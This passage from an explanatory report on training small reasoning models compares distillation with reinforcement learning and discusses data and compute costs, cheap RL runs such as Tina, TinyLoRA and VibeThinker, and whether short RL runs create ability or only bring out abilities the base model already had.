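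The hard part of copying DeepSeek's approach is getting the data. An outsider would need several hundred thousand problems with checkable answers and a teacher model to attempt each one several times. Sending that many requests to a company's model might attract the company's attention, but an outsider could run R1 independently, since its weights are public and DeepSeek provides instructions for running it on 16 H800s.

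### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could reach the same level without a teacher by running large-scale RLVR on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model it used for distillation. The run covered mathematics, code and science and lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
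|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. When the most common of 64 answers was used, distillation still led on AIME, with 83.3% against 60.0%. The model trained with reinforcement learning was about level with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

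The reinforcement learning run also used more computation than the distillation run. Its ten thousand steps of 512 attempts make 5.1 million attempts. The paper does not give their average length, but if it was 5,000 tokens, then at 10 operations per parameter per token the run took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, three to five times as much as the distillation run. The gap in GPU-hours would be larger, because generating text uses the chips inefficiently.

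The difference probably arises because a model can't learn through RLVR from a problem it never solves, whereas a teacher can supply a complete solution. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. RLVR produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B did work, raising its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored far higher, at 55.5%, though it had a newer base model.

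The comparison counts only the resources used in the last step. Before there was anything to distil, someone had to pretrain a far larger model and then run reinforcement learning on it. Distillation takes few resources only when a strong model already exists to distil from. DeepSeek draws a similar conclusion and adds that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

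The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each one's answers to mathematics questions, using 31,600 examples per teacher. Models trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 71.6% on three mathematics tests, against 64.8% for those trained on R1's, even though R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on several tests, including GPQA Diamond by 8 points. Models trained on answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 49.0%. QwQ-32B has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, so a good teacher can be much easier to run than R1.

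### What more data buys

OpenThoughts, a collaboration among Stanford, the University of Washington, the company Bespoke Labs and others, built a series of public datasets for distillation. Its 7-billion-parameter models improved with each new dataset.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
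| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last step added only a fifth more data but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points. The team had also changed its sources of questions, its filters and its teacher (from R1 to QwQ-32B) between those two versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to quantity alone.

Guha and colleagues held each recipe fixed and varied the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. Scores rose with more examples, more clearly in mathematics and code than in science. They later trained on increasingly large subsets of the 1.2-million-example set and found that it outperformed rival datasets, including the small curated sets from s1 and LIMO, at every size they tried.

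These gains come from multiplying the data many times. In one of the project's filtering experiments, a model trained on 63,200 answers averaged 41.9% across eight tests, while one trained on a random half of those answers averaged 41.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.4 points, so doubling the data made no measurable difference.

In the same experiment, keeping only the answers that a GPT model judged correct lowered the average to 40.0%. Like s1's result, this suggests that DeepSeek's strict checking may not have been essential. The choice of questions mattered more. For mathematics and science, selecting the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model worked best, which is similar to s1's use of long traces. For code, taking questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% from sixteen sources.

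A larger dataset does not need proportionally more questions. Guha and colleagues found that having the teacher model answer each question 16 times worked about as well as using more questions with fewer answers each. If every question in the final set has 16 answers, its 1.2 million examples come from about 75,000 questions. A team with a good teacher model and a moderate number of problems can therefore use computation to generate most of its data.

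The extra data makes the training run bigger. OpenThinker3-7B went through its 1.2 million examples five times, which took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP if the examples were as long as DeepSeek's. That is a little less than the estimate for R1's 32-billion-parameter student. Finding the recipe took much more compute. The project ran over 1,000 experiments, most of them on 31,600 examples, and 1,000 runs of that size would take about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at the same assumed length.

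*NaturalThoughts* (2025) also contradicts the idea that a thousand examples are enough. It tested a wider range of tasks, in which knowledge matters as well as reasoning. Llama and Qwen students both improved when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even when the examples were chosen at random, and scores were still rising at 500,000. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also kept improving beyond 1,000 examples on all four tests. On general science and technology questions, the resulting model beat DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had the same teacher and more data.

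The size of the student seems to explain part of the difference from s1, where 59,000 examples were barely better than 1,000. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 17,000 R1 traces scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same traces scored 63.3%, according to the s1 team's comparison. The larger model had less left to gain from additional data, and the R1 student of that size scored 72.6% with nearly 50 times as many examples. Among 7-billion-parameter models, going from 17,000 examples to DeepSeek's 800,000 gained about 40 points, although some of that probably came from DeepSeek's starting model being specialised in mathematics.

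The amount of data needed also depends on the subject, as the 70-billion-parameter result in *NaturalThoughts* indicates. Like the LIMO team, Li and colleagues attribute the success of small datasets to what the base model can already do. They add that a dataset's coverage depends on its sources, filters and teacher rather than its size. A thousand traces may be enough to get a large, mathematically trained model to reason at length about competition problems, but the evidence suggests that a smaller model or a broader range of subjects requires much more data.

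### Small distilled models after R1

By June 2025, OpenThinker3-7B had overtaken the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Guha and colleagues report that it scored an average of 12.4 points higher across 12 tests, including GPQA Diamond, where it led by 20.5 points.

The size of OpenThinker3-7B's lead on GPQA depends on which score is used for DeepSeek's distilled model. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. On MATH500, OpenThinker3-7B scored 90.0%, above the 88.0% that Guha and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's model but below the 92.8% that DeepSeek reported. The lead on AIME 2024 is more certain because OpenThinker3-7B's 69.0% exceeds both scores for DeepSeek's model (51.3% and 55.5%).

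Differences in the prompt can produce gaps this large. Guha and colleagues scored Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B at 55.9% on GPQA Diamond with an instruction that turns on its reasoning, and at 23.2% without it. They do not establish whether the prompt had a similar effect on DeepSeek's model.

R1's distilled models could also be improved further, as DeepSeek had predicted. Two other teams applied reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, producing AceReason and Skywork-OR1. In Guha and colleagues' tests, these averaged 52.9% and 51.6%, compared with 42.9% for the original distilled model and 55.3% for OpenThinker3-7B.

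Newer small models are harder to use as evidence about distillation. In a 2026 comparison of open-weight reasoning models, Hariri and colleagues report that developers combine distillation with reinforcement learning, switchable thinking modes and merging the weights of several models. Two models of the same size can differ in all of these, and in how long they are allowed to think during a test, so a higher score for the newer one does not show that distillation itself has improved.

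## How little reinforcement learning is enough?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made more than five million attempts at problems during training, which made reinforcement learning seem practical only for large developers. Several teams have since reported large gains from runs that cost very little, used very few training problems or trained very few weights. None of these factors determines how much computation a run takes.

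### One step of GRPO

The cheapest of these runs is a convenient example. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each step, the model wrote four answers to each of eight questions, using up to 3,584 tokens per answer. A program rewarded right answers and added a smaller reward for following the required format. The training software then compared the four answers to each question and adjusted the weights to favour the better ones. The score that each answer gets from this comparison is called its advantage:

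advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The rarer outcome among the answers to a question always gets the larger adjustment. If three of four answers are right, the average reward (leaving out the reward for format) is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If only one answer is right, it has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58.

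An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need a second model.

Every token in an answer receives the answer's advantage, so training on a right answer also makes any muddled step in it more likely. To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, the software compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated it, and gives no credit for change past a set limit. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a right answer started at a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 does not improve the training objective any further.

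### Why sampling takes most of the time

Updating the weights requires more arithmetic per token than sampling, but sampling still takes most of the time in many training runs because the model generates its answers one token at a time. A 3,000-token answer requires 3,000 forward passes in sequence, since each token depends on the ones before it. During the update, the answer already exists, so one forward and one backward pass can process all 3,000 tokens together.

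Each of those 3,000 runs also has to read the model's weights from memory. The software generates many answers at once so that they share each read, but GRPO adds work by requiring several answers to every question.

Many teams reserve at least one chip for sampling. Wang, Asilis and colleagues ran sampling and training on the same two chips, which probably made the run slower but reduced the hardware they needed.

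The computation in a run depends mainly on the number of steps, the number of answers per step, the length of the answers and the size of the model. Reusing the same problem doesn't reduce the computation needed for each answer.

### Tina: a $9 result

Tina started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Wang, Asilis and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on about 7,000 mathematics problems. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every 50 steps and tested each one. The best checkpoint, from step 450, solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (43.3%), compared with 7 for the starting model.

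Training to step 450, the best checkpoint, cost $8, and testing that checkpoint cost $1. These figures use a rental price of about $1 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's L40S, a cheaper chip than the H100. Nobody could have known in advance that step 450 would be the best, though. Training on all the problems once and testing every checkpoint cost $31, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526.

| Tina checkpoint | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
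|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3 | 41.2 |
| Step 50 | 33.3 | 47.7 |
| Step 400 | 26.7 | 43.6 |
| Step 450 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Step 500 | 20.0 | 43.1 |
| Step 550 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Mean of all 17 checkpoints | 32.5 | 46.0 |

Fifty training steps after its best result, the model scored below its starting point on AIME. A model this small is unlikely to have learned and forgotten so much in 50 steps, so most of the swing is probably due to chance. Each score comes from a single attempt at 30 problems, and choosing the highest of 17 noisy scores exaggerates the gain.

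The mean of all the checkpoints gives a better estimate of the gain, about 9 points on AIME 2024 and 5 points across the six tests. That is roughly half the gain at step 450. Even the 9-point AIME gain may be an overestimate, because DeepSeek measured a higher score for the starting model, 28.9%. Some of the improvement does seem real, since all 17 checkpoints beat the starting model's six-test average. Much of it was present by step 50, after about a dollar's worth of training.

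The run also used little compute. By step 450 the model had generated 450 × 32 = 14,400 answers, or at most 52 million tokens. With LoRA, each token takes about 8 operations per parameter instead of 10, so the total is at most 8 × 1.5 billion × 52 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for s1. DeepSeek had used at least 130 times as much compute as this run to distill the starting model.

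### One problem, nearly two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few problems a training run needs. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained mostly on mathematical data. Training on a single problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

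The 73.6% came from a geometry problem. A simple algebra problem worked almost as well. In that problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

The relation is P = kAV³, and the first case gives k = 4 ÷ (2 × 512) = 1/256. The second case then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7, slightly below the answer key's 12.8. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%. Replacing the key's answer with 12.7 made little difference to the result.

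The team filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times, for a total of 1,024 attempts per step. The model trained on the wind problem reached its best MATH500 score at step 1,860, after 1.9 million attempts, more than a third of the number R1-Zero made.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 |
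| Wind problem | 74.0 | 16.7 |
| Geometry problem | 74.4 | 17.1 |
| 1,209 problems | 75.2 | 18.8 |
| Bonus for varied output, no reward for right answers | 63.4 | 8.8 |

This table shows the score from the best checkpoint for each test, so some scores are slightly higher than the headline figures, which come from the checkpoint with the best average over six tests.

For the run in the last row, Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model only with the small bonus for varied output that their software gives by default. Its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points in 20 steps, even though it received no information about which answers were right. The untrained model often failed to present an answer properly. On one test problem, it repeated the question and then the word "Highlight" until it reached its output limit. The team acknowledges that correcting the format explains much of the gain from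 training on some of the problems, and on the full set of 1,209.

The starting score also depends on how the test is run. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reasoning model built from the same base, lists the base model at 58.5% on MATH500. From that starting score, the gain to 73.6% would be about 15 points instead of 38.

By step 100, the model was answering the wind problem correctly on nearly every training attempt, so most of the later attempts had an advantage of zero. Its average over the six tests still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. The bonus for varied output seems to be part of the reason, because without it the model improved little after step 150. By step 1,860, the model was padding its solution to the wind problem with nonsense in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

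The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. The team first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, then ranked them by how much its success rate on each one varied. But training on just one problem raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points for 12 of the 14 problems reported, including some ranked near the bottom. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

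The base model affected the gain more than the number of training problems did. Training on the wind problem alone raised the six-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 17.8 points, but raised that of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.5. Training Llama on the full set instead raised its average by just 2.3 points. For both models, the single problem produced most of the gain that the full set did.

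### Thirteen trained parameters

In February 2026, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, kept thousands of problems and reduced the number of trained weights. LoRA leaves each large matrix of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, which it trains:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while A and B can contain as few as 8,000 in total. A model has hundreds of such matrices, so even the smallest LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable weights.

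The team's method, TinyLoRA, reduces the number of trained values much further by restricting the directions in which W can change. It finds the two directions in which W has the strongest effect and adds a small adjustment along them. The adjustment is built from fixed random matrices, and training changes only the values that set how much of each one to use. Many of the model's weight matrices can share the same value, so the total number of trained values can fall as low as one.

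Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems much easier than AIME.

| Trained parameters | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The scores are percentages on GSM8K. Models trained by SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match those trained by reinforcement learning.

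The team attributes the difference to how much information each method requires a model to absorb. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example, including wording and other details that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. The random details of the attempts tend to cancel out over many samples, while whatever helps the model succeed accumulates. This is still a hypothesis. The SFT comparison used supplied answers, and Morris and colleagues say the dynamics may change when a model trains on its own outputs.

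The baseline is a problem here too, because it changes the size of the measured gain. In a second set of experiments, the team compared its models with published scores for the same untrained Qwen model, including 88.2% on GSM8K. With 13 parameters trained on a harder set of problems, the model scored 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of the 15 in the other comparison.

The harder tests are better evidence because the model had more room to improve. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised its average over six tests from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training only 13 parameters produced two-thirds of that gain, for an average of 50.1%, and training 196 produced 87% of it, for an average of 53.2%.

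Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and improved very little with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that models may already have the knowledge they need and only have to change their style, for instance by writing longer answers.

Training only 13 parameters saved little computation. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, for a total of 90,000 answers. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, the run took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for training every weight. The saving was small because the model still used all its weights to write every answer, and calculating how to change the 13 parameters still required a pass through the whole network. For each update size, the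 team tried seven learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) with three random seeds each, making 21 runs per size.

The result of training shrinks to thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes in 16-bit format but are useful only with the same base model and the matching fixed matrices.

### Four meanings of "small"

The three runs are small in different ways, and ranking them by one measure gives a misleading idea of the others.

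| Run | Distinct problems | Trained parameters | Answers written | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, to step 450 | 3,600 | LoRA adapter | 14,400 | up to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| TinyLoRA, one GSM8K run | 7,500 | 13 | 90,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Wind problem, to step 1,860 | 1 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The estimate for the run trained only on the wind problem assumes 1,000 tokens per answer and 10 operations per parameter per token. That run probably used the most computation of the three, about 50 times as much as Tina and three times as much as s1, which had a thousand examples. The order is reversed if the runs are ranked by number of training problems.

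Most of the wind problem's benefit came in the first 100 steps, which would have taken about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same assumptions, close to the compute used in the other two runs. For models that are already well prepared, around 10¹⁸ FLOP of reinforcement learning seems to be enough for a visible gain in mathematics, though the reported size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

A fourth measure is cost in dollars, which depends on the chip and its rental price as well as the amount of computation. The cost given for Tina also excludes what DeepSeek and Alibaba spent on the model it started from.

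### What a few thousand dollars buys

The next group of models cost about a thousand times as much as Tina. Xu, Zhou and colleagues compare their own model, VibeThinker-1.5B, with two others:

| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | 43.1 | 31.5 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | 80.3 | 74.4 |
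| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | 258,000 (H800) | $535,000 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

A team at UC Berkeley trained DeepScaleR from the same distilled model as Tina, using about 40,000 problems. It scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, almost the same as Tina's 43.3%, but cost about 500 times as much. However, Tina's score comes from a single attempt by its best checkpoint, whereas DeepScaleR's must be an average over several attempts, because 43.1% is not a whole number of problems out of 30.

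Wang, Asilis and colleagues made a closer comparison by training another Tina model on DeepScaleR's problems for $84. Its best checkpoint averaged 48.4% over six tests, compared with 48.7% for DeepScaleR. But the Tina model's ten checkpoints averaged only 42.5%, barely above the starting model's 41.2%, and by step 2,500 the score had fallen to 34.5%. DeepScaleR's higher spending may have produced a more dependable result, even if a lucky checkpoint from a cheap run could match it on these tests.

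VibeThinker-1.5B, released by the Chinese company Sina Weibo in November 2025, is a much larger advance. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model used for the wind problem. Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured that model at 6.7% on AIME 2024 and 4.3% on AIME 2025. Tina and DeepScaleR started from models that were already distilled, whereas the VibeThinker team added distillation as the first stage of its own training. The $7,800 cost covers both the distillation and the reinforcement learning.

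The team designed the distillation stage to produce a model that could solve problems in many different ways, so that reinforcement learning would have a wider range of right answers to reinforce. During SFT it tested checkpoints separately on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject it kept the checkpoint with the best pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. It then averaged the weights of the four checkpoints into a single model.

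The second stage used a variant of GRPO that concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time. It multiplies each advantage by

weight = exp(−λ × D)

where D measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%, and λ sets how strongly the distance counts. With λ = 1, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1. At a success rate of 75% the weight is 0.88, and at 90% it is 0.69. Training began with mathematics and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, doubled the limit, and then moved on to programming.

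VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original R1, whose training cost $294,000. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 0.2 points higher than VibeThinker-1.5B at 69 times the cost. Much of the cost difference comes from model size, since a larger model needs more computation for every sampled token. MiniMax was also training its model for a wider range of work, so the scores show what it costs to reach a given level in competition mathematics but are little evidence of what it would cost to match MiniMax-M1 in general.

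DeepScaleR and VibeThinker-1.5B used almost the same number of GPU-hours, but VibeThinker-1.5B was trained on H800s, which have about three times the peak speed of the A100s used for DeepScaleR. Its 43-point lead on AIME 2025 is still far larger than three times the computation would be expected to produce. Better distillation data, the new training method or both could explain the lead. The two models also had different starting points, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

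### VibeThinker-3B

By 2026, small models could far exceed the 2025 results. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a successor with 3 billion parameters, which Sina Weibo released in June. It scores 91.4% on AIME 2025 and 94.3% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scores about the same on AIME 2026. Both models miss fewer than two problems on that exam on average, so it can no longer separate them well. VibeThinker-3B remains well behind the largest models on tests of scientific knowledge.

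It started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model specialised in programming, and its training was much more elaborate than Tina's. The team first distilled traces from stronger models, making five passes through the full dataset. It then made two passes through a harder subset, limited to traces of at least 5,000 tokens for problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

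The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science. Before each phase, they removed problems that the model always or never solved. Gradually raising the limit on answer length had worked for the smaller model, but the 3-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason at length. A tight limit early in training damaged that ability, and later training could not fully restore it. The team therefore used a limit of about 64,000 tokens from the start.

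The team then used SFT on correct solutions from the reinforcement learning checkpoints to combine their skills in one model, and finished with a last round of reinforcement learning on following instructions. The whole process probably cost more than VibeThinker-1.5B's $7,800, because the model had twice as many parameters, the training had more stages and the answers were much longer.

The team also used test-time compute to raise the finished model's AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1%, or by a little less than one problem, without further training. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five important claims from each and tries to refute them. Each solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a single refuted claim reduces the weight from 1 to 0.33. The final answer is the one with the largest total weight across the solutions.

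## Does a small run create ability or bring out what the model already had?

Training on the wind problem alone helped a Qwen model much more than a Llama model, and TinyLoRA got most of its gain by training thirteen parameters. Results like these suggest elicitation, meaning that the base model already had the ability and the small run made the model use it reliably. For short runs of reinforcement learning, the evidence mostly favours elicitation over the alternative, that post-training creates ability the base model lacked. Distillation can pass on some of a teacher model's ability, and longer or more elaborate reinforcement learning sometimes seems to add ability too.

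### From LIMA to LIMO

For chat assistants, *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to teach this. The LIMA team collected 1,000 examples, with varied questions and a consistent style of answer.

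Ye and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning in their LIMO hypothesis, although solving olympiad problems seems to take more than style. They suggest that a few examples could activate any reasoning ability, however complex, if two conditions hold. Pretraining must have supplied the relevant knowledge, and the model must have room to use it, which means enough test-time compute for long working and examples that demonstrate such working. For the first condition, they point out that Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice their figure for all of Llama 2's training data. Their experiments are much narrower than the hypothesis, covering only mathematics and other exam questions.

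Yang takes a similar view of s1. His dissertation discusses sample-efficient reasoning under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability".

"Already had" can mean several things. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis cite three kinds of evidence: that it is enough to train on a few examples, to change a few parameters, or to write a good prompt. LIMO is evidence of the first kind and TinyLoRA of the second. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most experiments use a simpler criterion, which is whether the base model ever solves the problem in many attempts.

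### How pass@k works

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers usually sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are right and k is 5, the fraction is 56 ÷ 252, or about 22%, so pass@5 is about 78%.

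After reinforcement learning, a model can score higher when allowed few attempts per problem (small k) but lower when allowed many (large k). Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 | 35.9 | 54.5 | 99.7 |
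| After reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test's problems over many attempts. Researchers call this sharpening, because training makes the model give the answers it was already likely to give even more often.

### Base models given many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems,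 a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
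|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 steps produced about 15 of the 18 points gained at pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about 3 points at pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. So a short run gave most of the benefit here while losing little of the base model's range.

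The trained models rarely solved anything new. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can reach, but their results include a small exception. They trained the same base model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The base model's score left little room for improvement on that test.

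Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for pass@k. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries on about 64% of problems. Language models don't pick numbers at random, but they do reach some right answers through faulty working. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Programming is less vulnerable to guessing because a program has to pass a set of tests, and the results there were similar.

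*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, RLVR improved on the base model at every k up to 1,024. This result is hard to reconcile with the hand checks, although those covered only a few dozen problems. Grading a whole trace is also harder than comparing a final number with an answer key, so the stricter measure introduces additional grading errors.

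Too few attempts cause the opposite mistake, making training seem to create abilities the model already had. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 will fail 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports eight problems that a base model and its RL-trained version both failed in all 16 attempts, while a third system solved each at least once. The researchers had picked the problems because the third system solved them, which exaggerated its ability. With 256 attempts per problem, the third system's accuracy fell from 9.4% to 3.6%, and the researchers decided not to count the problems as evidence of new ability.

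*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before a short run of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Its wrong answers were the ones it considered most probable. When the researchers sampled other answers from the model as it was before the run, 23.5% were right, and the model solved each of the 29 problems within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

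Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat its base model at every k they tested, so it had apparently learned ways of solving problems that the base model almost never used. But DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 samples, so this does not show that a thousand traces would have the same effect. s1 and LIMO may be closer to only bringing out abilities the base model already had. The base model's failure to match s1-32B by majority voting doesn't rule this out, because voting works only when the right answer is the most common one.

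### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing habits, it might work even when the rewards don't indicate which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*, running GRPO for 300 steps and changing only the reward rule.

| The model earned a reward for | Change in MATH500 score (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
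| The answer it had most often given before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must reflect something the model could already do.

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit. Before training, the model wrote Python code in its working in 65% of answers, though it could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. This increase can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points, and even 100% would have added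 only 11.5.

Random rewards can have a consistent effect even though good and bad answers are equally likely to get them. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the limit that GRPO places on each change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, GRPO gives no credit for raising a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012, but a token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. The limit therefore tends to favour what the model already does often, which raises its score if those habits are good.

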